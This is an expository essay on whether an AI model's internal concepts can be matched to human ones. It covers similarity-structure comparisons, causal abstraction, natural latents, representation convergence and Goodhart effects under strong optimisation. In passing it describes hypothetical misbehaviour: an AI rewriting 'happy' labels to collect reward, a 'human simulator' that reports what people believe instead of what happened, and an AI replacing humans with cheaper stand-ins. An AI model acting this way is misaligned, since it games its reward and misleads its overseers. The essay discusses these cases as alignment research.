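The sum covers every choice of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. A term is large if *i* goes with *k* and *j* with *l*, but the distance between *i* and *j* differs greatly from that between *k* and *l*. The algorithm can settle on a poor solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times and kept the result with the lowest sum. The table compares each set of differences with those of people with typical colour vision. LAB and RGB are standard systems for describing colours with three numbers. Guessing would match about one colour correctly.

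| Compared with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours correctly matched, of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

LAB correlates with people almost as well as GPT-4 does, but the algorithm could match only four of its colours. A good correlation is therefore weak evidence that structure alone can identify individual items. But even when the algorithm fails, the two sides may still have much in common. People with red-green colour blindness talk about colours with everyone else, using shared words and objects to make matches that the table of differences doesn't provide.

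GPT-4's colour ratings have nearly the same structure as people's. But people have written a great deal about colours, so GPT-4 may have predicted how people would rate them. In that case, the algorithm matched people's ratings with a good simulation of those ratings. This hardly matters for colours, because the human concept is mostly about how colours look to people. It matters a lot for a concept like whether a diamond is in a vault, which doesn't depend on how things look to people.

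### Several perfect matches

Colours can be matched this way because their relations are uneven. If they weren't, several pairings would fit equally well. Suppose a person and a model both place the seven weekdays evenly around a circle. Pairing each day with the next one preserves every distance, and so does reversing the order of the days. In total, 14 pairings fit perfectly, but only one is right. A model with a wrong pairing would still have a perfect metric match, but it could treat a Monday appointment as a Tuesday one.

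If the ten values in Schwartz's circle were evenly spaced, 20 different ways of matching a model's values to human values would fit perfectly. One of them, a half turn of the circle, matches power with universalism and achievement with benevolence. Real values aren't evenly spaced, but only small irregularities in the spacing distinguish these matchings, and noise in the data can easily hide those irregularities.

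The same thing happens in the earlier example of four acts. The model's four points form a rectangle, so flipping it or rotating it by half a turn changes none of the six distances between the points. Four of the 24 possible pairings therefore have the same correlation with the people's ratings, 0.94, and no other pairing has a higher one. One of these four pairings matches whipping a dog with forgetting to collect a child from school.

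Known pairs can break such ties. For the evenly spaced week, any two days are enough. In a space of *d* dimensions, *d* + 1 known pairs fix a metric match if the points don't all lie in a space of fewer dimensions. No finite number of pairs can fix a topological match, because a homeomorphism can keep any finite set of points in place and still move others.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how things relate to one another but not what the relations are. Newman replied that knowing only the structure would tell us almost nothing, because any collection with enough members has any structure you like.

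For example, we can name seven objects on a desk after the days of the week and call two of them "adjacent" if their names are consecutive days. The objects then have the structure of a week. This relation is artificial but still a relation, so if we say only that *some* relation among the objects has this structure, we say only that there are enough objects. To say more, we must specify which relation we mean. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

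Comparing similarity tables avoids the objection because researchers choose the relation first, such as people's ratings or the straight-line distance between activations. But the objection applies again if they can use any relation among the activations that gives the right answer.

### When any network matches any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about neural networks. They study causal abstraction, a method for showing that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They change the activations that supposedly represent one variable and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it tests how the activations affect the output.

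The theorem shows that if the map can be any one-to-one function, a perfect map always exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some pattern of activations in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
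- The network gives the right answers for the task.

These conditions are easy for most language models to meet. If every input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them, work out the values of the algorithm's variables, and choose activations that lead to the right output. The map is then computing the algorithm itself, so the match comes from the map, as it came from the names in the example of the objects on the desk.

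The theorem doesn't rule out that a perfect map might be impossible to find in practice, or might fail on new inputs. So Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on held-out examples. One task was to complete a sentence in which Kristi gives something to Juana, after both names have appeared. The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order of the names.

The experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched models of every size, including two that were too small to learn the task. The map also reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A map limited to rotations and reflections came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's skill.

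On a simpler task, checking whether pairs of inputs were equal, rotations did much worse in a network's third layer than in its earlier layers, but the difference disappeared with a nonlinear map. The rotation results alone therefore don't establish that the network stores the relevant variables early. The most flexible map was right more than 80 percent of the time even on an untrained network.

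The nonlinear maps in these experiments were reversible networks made of continuous functions, so they were homeomorphisms of the activation space. A topological match therefore means very little if researchers can choose the map freely.

### Which limits give a match content

A match is informative only if the map could have failed to produce it. The most important limit is therefore on the kind of map allowed, and researchers should set it before they look for a fit. If the map can only rotate, shift and rescale the space, two cases set the scale and a third can contradict the match. A linear map is much more flexible. With 2,048 activations and a constant, it can reproduce any human scores for up to 2,049 cases, unless the cases happen to line up in some way. So a perfect linear fit to 93 colours would not by itself be evidence of a match.

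A second check is to test the map on new cases, where a map that has only memorised its examples will usually fail. But Sutter and colleagues' maps passed this test on untrained models, so the test isn't enough for very flexible maps.

Comparing the result with one for an untrained network is a better test of what training contributed. In a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Kim describes applying this test to a popular method of explaining image classifiers, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. When Kim and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the highlighted pictures looked virtually the same as before, so the explanations depended very little on what the network had learned.

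Strict limits on the map also cause problems, because some model concepts are curved, as hues and dates are, and a map that can only rotate the space may miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and argue that there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Until someone finds one, researchers can report how accurate maps of increasing complexity are on trained and untrained networks. A simple map that works only on the trained network is good evidence of a match, but if only a very complicated map works, the concept may come from the map rather than the model.

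For values, the map should also keep some things fixed, as de Blanc's did. The model concept matched to cruelty should respond to descriptions of cruel acts, and changing it should change what the model does about them. These requirements rule out maps that rotate the days of the week or reverse a scale, which distances alone allow. They distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator only if some of the descriptions are misleading and the researchers know the truth.

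### What makes a concept about something

Metasemantics is the branch of philosophy that studies why words mean what they do. Ramidi and Scharp use it to explain why separately trained systems often have similar structures. People come across mountains and trails together, so they write about and photograph them together, and a text model and an image model both pick up the pattern. On this view, a representation is about mountains because mountains played the right part in producing it, and its place among other representations reflects that history.

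This would answer Newman's objection by counting only relations with the right causes. It would also settle which day is Monday in two evenly spaced weeks. But Ramidi and Scharp only sketch the theory, and the causes don't always identify a single concept. For example, when police reports are accurate, the same events shape a model's concept of what happened and its concept of what readers believe happened. The causes can distinguish these concepts only if the model's history includes cases where readers were wrong.

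The theory allows for words that refer to nothing, such as "dragon". The English word and its Portuguese counterpart still have similar places among words for serpents and monsters. Ramidi and Scharp mention that many philosophers think moral words such as "good" don't describe the world at all. If those philosophers are right, we can't use anything outside human thought and practice to match a model's concept of goodness to ours. We would have to rely on how people use the word, which is what a human simulator predicts. For such concepts, simulating people's judgment might be closer to what we want than it is for diamonds, although we would still want the judgment of people who knew the facts.

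Two systems may also have similar structures partly because they share tools. Ramidi and Scharp point out that many systems process their data in similar ways, which may give different kinds of data the same shape. Engineers also design cameras and microphones around human senses.

### Concepts without a counterpart

Some concepts may have no counterpart. Kim pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles and calls the machine-only part "M minus H". Kim expects much of machines' surprising behaviour to come from this part, including AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. People can also care about something that a machine has no concept for.

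Human cultures have such gaps too. Kim's example is the Korean word *jeong*, which names a feeling that is more than liking and less than love, is never romantic, and takes time to grow. An English speaker can learn the concept, but only by learning a lot about Korean culture. Kim argues that people will also have to expand their concepts to understand machines, and shouldn't force everything a machine does into concepts they already have.

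Kim and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that were more active along the lines of play it chose than along those it rejected. They discarded the 96 percent of concepts that they couldn't teach to another program. They also kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

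Grandmasters then chose moves in a set of positions, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All of them did better on the new positions, some much better, although there were concepts that none of them learned. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces to get a stronger position in the long run. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of positions could explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that teaching people can close some of the gap.

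Chess makes it unusually easy to test whether an AI's concept is worth learning, because the better player wins. No tournament could show that a moral concept was worth learning if an AI had it and people lacked it. Theorists of natural latents, which are variables that different learners should find in the same data, hope that such gaps between AIs and people will be rare for everyday concepts.

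### When the model's concepts change

Even a correct pairing can break as a model learns. Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). It happens when the features behind a goal stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to carry the goal over to the new situation. Armstrong considers it central to alignment because concepts such as human flourishing have no precise definition across all the futures an AI could bring about.

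Suppose an AI learns to tell happy faces from sad ones, and every picture in its training data has the right word, "happy" or "sad", written on it. The AI doesn't need to distinguish the face from the word. If it later learns to change the words, it could get its reward by writing "happy" on pictures of sad people. Armstrong wants the AI to detect that the face and the word no longer match and to generate several possible interpretations of its goal, so that someone can choose between them.

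There may be far too many candidate features. In another example, each picture shows the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features that could determine the label, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve of either digit could also determine it. Armstrong suggests looking at unlabelled pictures. If these often have a one above a zero, the AI should treat the upper and lower digits as the main candidates. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it should consider those halves instead.

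Some concepts have only one plausible successor, as the Newtonian idea of energy does in relativity. Temperature has at least two, the quantity physicists define and the feeling of being hot or cold. An AI that had to keep people at a comfortable temperature would need to know which of these they cared about. Armstrong admits that no theory guarantees good extrapolation, but gives the example of political equality. The claim that all men are created equal eventually helped women win the vote, which few of the people who wrote it intended.

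When people's concepts change, a value may have no single successor, even if those people started with nearly the same concepts. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people who both oppose coercion and then come to see the mind as a group of parts that can put pressure on one another. One decides that only coercion of other people matters. The other also objects to coercion within the mind, and tries to rely less on guilt. Comparing their earlier concepts would have revealed almost no difference, and could not have shown which of them an AI should follow.

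Some human values may have no counterpart in a new ontology. The post *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* argues that it is hard to go on valuing "not betting" once you see every decision as a kind of bet, or faith in God once you stop believing in God. It suggests that happiness might also become hard to value if a complete theory of the mind didn't include the concept. Thane Ruthenis replies in the comments that people didn't stop valuing each other when they learned that they were made of atoms, but redefined what they valued in the new terms. On this view, real values survive any such change, and those that don't were only means to something else.

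Others in the discussion doubt this, because for some believers the value of everything else depends on God. Ruthenis's view is also hard to test, since we can always say afterwards that a lost value was never a real one. Another commenter argues that people have preferences about how others describe them, and that many would reject a description that left out happiness, however well it predicted their behaviour. An AI that respected those preferences would need people's agreement before it translated their values into its own new concepts.

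## Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

It would be much easier to find a model's counterpart to cruelty if very different minds tended to form the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a set of slides, Wentworth makes several claims that could be true or false separately:

- Small summaries: the information in one part of the world that matters far away usually fits into a summary much smaller than the part itself.
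- Human concepts: most human concepts are summaries of this kind.
- Convergence: many kinds of mind, built in different ways, arrive at roughly the same summaries.

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more about it than its temperature and pressure. This supports the claim that a small summary can capture most of what matters about a system from a distance. It doesn't show that the concept of cruelty is such a summary, or that an AI would use the concept if it were.

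### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one mind's concept is sure to translate into another's. They treat a concept as a latent variable, which a mind doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose a person and an AI both observe *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two separate parts of a gas, and agree on how likely every combination is. They may still explain what they see with different latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

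- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, learning *X*₁ reveals nothing more about *X*₂, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. You can work out the temperature from any part of the gas, and once you know it, studying the molecules in one part gives you almost no information about those in a distant part.

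Suppose a coin toss decides whether two cards are both red or both black, and a separate die roll sets the number on each card. Colour is then an exact natural latent. It satisfies redundancy because we can work it out from either card, and mediation because, once we know it, seeing one card doesn't help us predict the other. Suppose an AI instead describes each deal by everything on the first card, such as "red 4". This satisfies mediation, because it includes the colour, but not redundancy, because we can't work out the 4 from the second card. So we can work out the colour from the AI's latent, but not the other way round.

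Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. If one latent satisfies mediation and another satisfies redundancy, the first determines the second, because anything that both observations reveal must be part of what connects them. A person's natural latent is therefore a function of any latent the AI might use that satisfies mediation. No other kind of latent has this guarantee, because the AI could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as its latent, and the person's latent is sure to be a function of the AI's only if each observation alone is enough to determine it. If the person and the AI both use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

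Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two answers nearly always match unless the coin is almost fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer for the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves an average uncertainty of at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits, about the answer.

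The guarantee still depends on strong assumptions. The two minds must make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, but an AI that predicts much better than people will disagree with them about many things. A natural latent may also not exist. A vet's report and a neighbour's account of the same dog both depend on its breed and injuries as well as on whether its owner was cruel, so cruelty alone fails the mediation condition.

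### What the theorem leaves open

Two natural latents can be functions of each other without matching in order, topology or distance. Suppose a person records the temperature of a gas as a whole number from 1 to 10, and an AI uses the same ten numbers in a scrambled order. Whatever the order, the AI's latent is just as natural as the person's, because both conditions for a natural latent depend on which observations go with each value, not on the order of the values. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the two minds draw the same distinctions. With finitely many values, this is a topological match only in the trivial sense that every pairing of four acts is.

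If a latent such as temperature is exactly natural, comparing the observations that two values make likely doesn't show how close the values are. Each observation is compatible with only one value, so the predictions for different values never overlap, and all the values come out equally far apart. To recover more informative distances, the person and the AI would have to agree on distances between the observations themselves, such as differences in the speed of molecules. When the latent is only approximately natural, the predictions for neighbouring values may overlap a little, which might reveal which values are neighbours, but Wentworth and Lorell don't derive such a result.

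The theorem also puts no limit on how long the translation might be, and ontology identification still has to be done. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that minds will converge. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, so a system that can pass on only a little information would tend to use it. It is also the largest latent that satisfies redundancy, so a system that can't rely on any single input would tend to keep track of it.

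Human judgments might supply natural latents. One of the paper's examples is a biased die rolled 1,000 times, where the bias is approximately a natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the last 500. Suppose 1,000 people judge how cruelly a dog was treated. If their judgments vary independently around a common view, either half of the group is enough to estimate that view, and an AI that explains both halves must represent it. But a false police report could mislead everyone in both halves. The AI would still have a concept of what people consider cruel, which is the concept a human simulator needs, but it might not have a concept of what happened to the dog.

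### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk where clerks keep answers in notebooks. Each notebook has a label listing the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk must fetch every notebook whose label lists any of them. The aim is for the clerks to fetch as little text in total as possible.

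Suppose the questions are about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, and each answer takes 10 pages, including the same 4 pages on differential equations. The table shows how many pages a clerk must fetch.

| Notebooks | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with everything | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One for each question | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One shared and two separate | 10 | 10 | 16 |

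The last arrangement is best for every visitor, and it makes differential equations a separate concept. Ordinary compression would aim only to make the whole collection short, even if answering any question then required unpacking all of it.

In the theory, the notebooks are latent variables and their length is measured in bits. A perfect condensation never requires fetching more information than the answers contain. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains that two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree if we count each latent and the more general ones above it as a single concept. Each concept in one condensation is then a function of its counterpart in the other. The post also shows that the agreement of natural latents is a special case of this result.

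Condensation can therefore cover concepts at several levels. The post's example is a set of 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups of two. A good condensation has one latent for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre and one for the shape all the clusters share. But this works well only if a few points are enough to estimate these latents, and agreement is perfect only if one point is enough.

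The theory in *Condensation* guarantees no more order, topology or distance than natural latents do, since it too establishes only that concepts are functions of each other. It also depends on the choice of starting variables. *Condensation* suggests thinking of these as the questions that interest us, so minds with different interests might organise the same facts differently.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

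Researchers can test convergence more directly in trained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either might represent that world in the same way.

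"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to arrive at similar representations. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A larger network is also more likely to find the best representation, and training seems to favour simple solutions.

Their measure compares each case's nearest neighbours in the two representation spaces. They find the *k* nearest cases in each space, calculate the fraction that the two spaces share, and average this fraction over all the cases. In the earlier example of four acts, people and the model agree on every act's nearest neighbour, so the score for *k* = 1 is a perfect 1. Doubling the second unit's readings lowers that score to 0 but leaves the score for *k* = 2 at 1. The result can depend heavily on how many neighbours we count.

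Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models tended to match vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

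Their mathematical argument leads to a much closer match. It assumes that every event in the world has exactly one picture and one caption. Some networks learn by telling things that occur together from things paired at random. With enough data, the inner product of such a network's vectors for *a* and *b* becomes

*K*(*a*, *b*) + *c*, where *K*(*a*, *b*) = log(*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*)))

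Here *c* is a constant and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. If red and orange each have a probability of 0.1, they would occur together by chance with a probability of 0.01. If the actual probability is 0.04, *K* is log 4, or about 1.39. Because pictures and captions correspond one to one, *K* is the same for both.

The argument also implies that distances match, because the constant cancels out of the squared distance between the vectors for *a* and *b*, which is *K*(*a*, *a*) + *K*(*b*, *b*) − 2*K*(*a*, *b*). The main evidence, however, concerns only shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues accept that real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. Following earlier work by Abdou and colleagues, they did find that colours have roughly the same layout in human perception, in language models and in a representation built from which colours occur together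 in pictures.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. If two networks have many dimensions and the test has few cases, several common measures give a positive score even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Larger models can therefore seem more alike than they are.

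To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the score many times. They then subtracted the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceeded, and rescaled the result so that a perfect match still scored 1. The next table shows how strongly the match between vision and language models was related to the language models' ability, across 204 pairs.

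| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which cases are neighbours, but not on how far apart the cases are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in how things relate to each other.

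This comparison mixes two differences, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the others cover the whole space and depend on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. To compare the whole space without using exact distances, the paper links the cases in order of closeness, keeping only links that connect separate pieces, and then counts the links that two models share. This score rose with model size much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

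They then made both tests stricter by giving less weight to pairs of cases whose distances differed between the two models. The number τ controls how strict the tests are. The last two columns show how much of each original score remained.

| τ | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Shared neighbours | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

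Some drop is inevitable as the test gets stricter, as You and colleagues point out. More tellingly, they found that larger models' advantage over smaller ones in matching also shrank. The loss of distances therefore matters more than whether the comparison is local or global. But the table also suggests that the distances often differ by only 10 or 20 percent for the pairs that count. That is far from an isometry, though it might be close enough for some purposes. It is also less impressive than it sounds, since distances in high-dimensional spaces can all be rather similar.

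Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. With only 1,024 cases to choose from, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be much like it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures and captions. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 cases to 0.008 with 15 million. With more choice, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the fall wasn't just due to a flaw in the measure.

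When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of cases at every size, the score stayed steady. So pictures and text seem to share broad categories but arrange the cases within them differently. Richer captions helped only up to a point. In another test with long captions, the rank correlation of distances between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 percent as high as between vision models. The improvement with ability also levelled off for recent language models, at least when tests of reasoning and knowledge measured ability.

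These results also limit what the two earlier studies can establish, since both relied on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that a low score may mean that a language model represents the scene differently, or only that it is sensitive to details of the caption. Correcting for this sensitivity changed the ranking of models in two datasets.

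Most of this evidence compares models with other models. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often want AI systems to reason as people do, which could make models more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The evidence from pictures is therefore weakest for the abstract concepts that matter most to values. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a broader objection, close to Newman's, that similar internal structures don't establish that two models represent the same thing.

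### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Wentworth thinks that the natural abstraction hypothesis accounts for most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doesn't think in our concepts. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considers what would follow if human concepts had no faithful translation into a powerful AI's ontology:

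- Nobody could give the AI human values or get it to follow instructions as people meant them, because nothing in it would stand for what the words mean.
- An AI that wanted to keep humans around would care about its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something cheaper that fitted it.
- Interpretability would find only rough correlations, which would fail in new situations.
- Corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would be possible only if it happened to be a concept that even an alien mind would share.

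Wentworth says that a 99 percent chance of doom would be a reasonable estimate in such a world. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is right about this. He also describes a less extreme version, in which a translation exists but is so long that developers would need great precision to instil it.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate than his earlier statement, as commenter Martin Randall noticed. He said he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected bigger differences in concepts about action, and the biggest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them.

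Yudkowsky considers corrigibility and human values heavily reflective. Wentworth agrees that much of what people value is reflective, since they care about their own feelings and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, if a robot only wanted to minimise the amount of blue in the world, its goal would hardly refer to the robot itself.

But a concept that is reflective for us need not be reflective for an AI, because our feelings are facts about the world that it may need to predict. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, argued that we could learn what an alien species values, or finds easy to understand, without using our own capacity for self-reflection. Lucius Bushnaq added that an AI would find it useful to represent even the values people profess but don't act on, because people use them to describe themselves and this affects what they do. A third commenter, xpym, objected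 that neither people's professed values nor their actual choices form a coherent whole that extends to very different circumstances.

These replies seem to weaken the claim that an AI couldn't learn our values from us, but they do less to weaken the claim that it wouldn't arrive at them by itself. Yudkowsky guessed that the larger disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably direct an AI towards a chosen goal, even if the AI has the right concept. Wentworth doubted that this was the larger disagreement, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either.

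### An AI that models everything as quantum fields

Another commenter, ozziegooen, couldn't see how an AI that talks with people could fail to use their concepts. Playing devil's advocate, Wentworth described an AI that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. It could hold a conversation by working out which sounds from its loudspeaker would lead to its target outcome, and pass an exam by simulating the examiner. Its model would contain human concepts only in that it contained simulated humans, and an instruction would have to be translated into a complete description in terms of fields.

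ozziegooen replied that the AI could still predict whether people would say that something counted as a "company", and act on that. The commenter dxu answered that this works while there is a real person to predict. Once the AI acts where nobody is present to judge, its goal depends on whatever stood in for that person during training. This might have been something as odd as the sound waves in one part of a room, which matched the person's opinions only while the person was there. Dukakis thought that predicting text would give the AI plenty of practice at extracting opinions from its simulations, and saw the remaining problem as one of generalising to new cases.

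This AI meets the conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem if its predictions agree with ours. A complete description of the fields determines every observation, so it satisfies the mediation condition, and every human concept that is a natural latent is a function of that description. The AI's description can therefore be translated into those concepts, but the AI has no reason to use the translation. So the theorem can't rule out the kind of AI that Yudkowsky's critics find implausible.

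No real computer could run such a simulation, as dxu accepts, and this is the better reason to doubt the example. A real AI has to summarise the world, and much of what it learns comes from human writing. David Jilk pointed out that an AI with no access to our concepts couldn't understand our books either, and would need a long time to rebuild science from the beginning. But limited computing power only gives an AI a reason to summarise the world in some way, and the best summary depends on what the AI needs to do.

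### Concepts for a purpose

Sotala had made a similar point in the *Concept Safety* posts, which treat concepts as tools that a mind develops for particular tasks. Weeds, for example, have little in common as plants, and the concept "weed" is useful mainly to someone who wants to grow something else. A botanist who never gardened could describe every plant in a field without it. Two minds can therefore observe the same world accurately and still have reason to divide it into different concepts.

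Huh and colleagues likewise limit their hypothesis to systems that must do well on many tasks. A program that predicts the structure of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may have almost nothing in common, and a narrow system may do better with a shortcut that doesn't represent reality. Different senses can also leave two systems with little in common. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, so that a tick's world consists of differences in heat and a bat's of echoes.

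An AI that works with people has a reason to learn many of their concepts, because it has to predict what they will say and do. For example, an AI that had to predict what gardeners do would soon need the concept of a weed.

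## How much error the match can bear under strong optimisation

An AI that learns our concepts by predicting what people say and do will learn them only approximately. An approximate concept of kindness may be good enough for describing a news story but not for searching billions of plans for the kindest one, because the search will favour any plan that scores as kinder under that concept than it really is.

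### Why one missing value could matter

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values in detail. For some values, he argues, losing just one would destroy all of that worth. He imagines a powerful mind with nearly every human value except boredom, which might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. A mind that knew which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real, might feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. Another might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible.

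Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not have anything like boredom, even though trying new things is useful. He expects most goal-seeking minds to explore only until further exploration stopped helping, then repeat the best option they had found. On his view, humans want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way we evolved.

In these examples a value is missing altogether. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith looks for an argument that covers values that are present but slightly wrong. The closest is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Two slightly different ways of scoring outcomes may agree well over a limited range, but a powerful search covers a far larger range, where the agreement may break down. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong measure could then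 be no better on the right measure than an outcome picked at random. Carlsmith adds that the argument isn't conclusive without an account of when or why the agreement breaks down.

### A search that reaches the tail

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a system considers a number of random plans and chooses the one that its concept of kindness scores highest. People value most plans at between 0 and 100, spread evenly, and the system scores these exactly as people do. But one plan in 10,000 is worthless to people, and the system scores it 101.

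| Plans searched | Chance of choosing a worthless plan | Average value with a perfect match | Average value with the model's concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.9 | 90.4 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 100.0 | 36.8 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 100.0 | Below 0.1 |

At first the loss grows roughly in proportion to the size of the search, from 0.1 points to 1 and then 9.5. When the system searches 10,000 plans, it does worse than picking a plan at random, which would be worth about 50 on average. If odd plans were a thousand times rarer, the same collapse would happen in a search a thousand times larger.

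The model's scores correlate with people's at 0.9994, so the correlation would not reveal the problem. Most tests would miss it too. For example, a random sample of 1,000 plans would contain no odd ones about 90 percent of the time. As with the rank correlations discussed earlier, the average hides the error in the plans that the system selects.

### Which errors get worse

Some much larger errors do less harm. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write a system's score as the true value of an outcome plus an error. Suppose the value and the error are independent and follow normal distributions of equal width centred on zero. The score then correlates with the value at only 0.71, but on average half of any gain in score is a gain in value, however long the search. An outcome that scores 8 is worth 4 on average, and one that scores 80 is worth 40.

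The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Almost every very high score then comes from a very large error. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the system demands higher and higher scores, the average true value of the outcomes it accepts falls back to the average for all outcomes. The proof assumes that the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail.

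In that case the search is useless but harmless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, more optimisation makes things worse. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution.

If the error depends on the true value, that relationship matters as well as the error's tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to occur with low values. Optimising the score in that example drives the true value towards zero, and a lighter tail makes it fall faster. The odd plans in the table are similar. The error is never more than 101 points, but it affects only worthless plans and makes them score higher than all the others.

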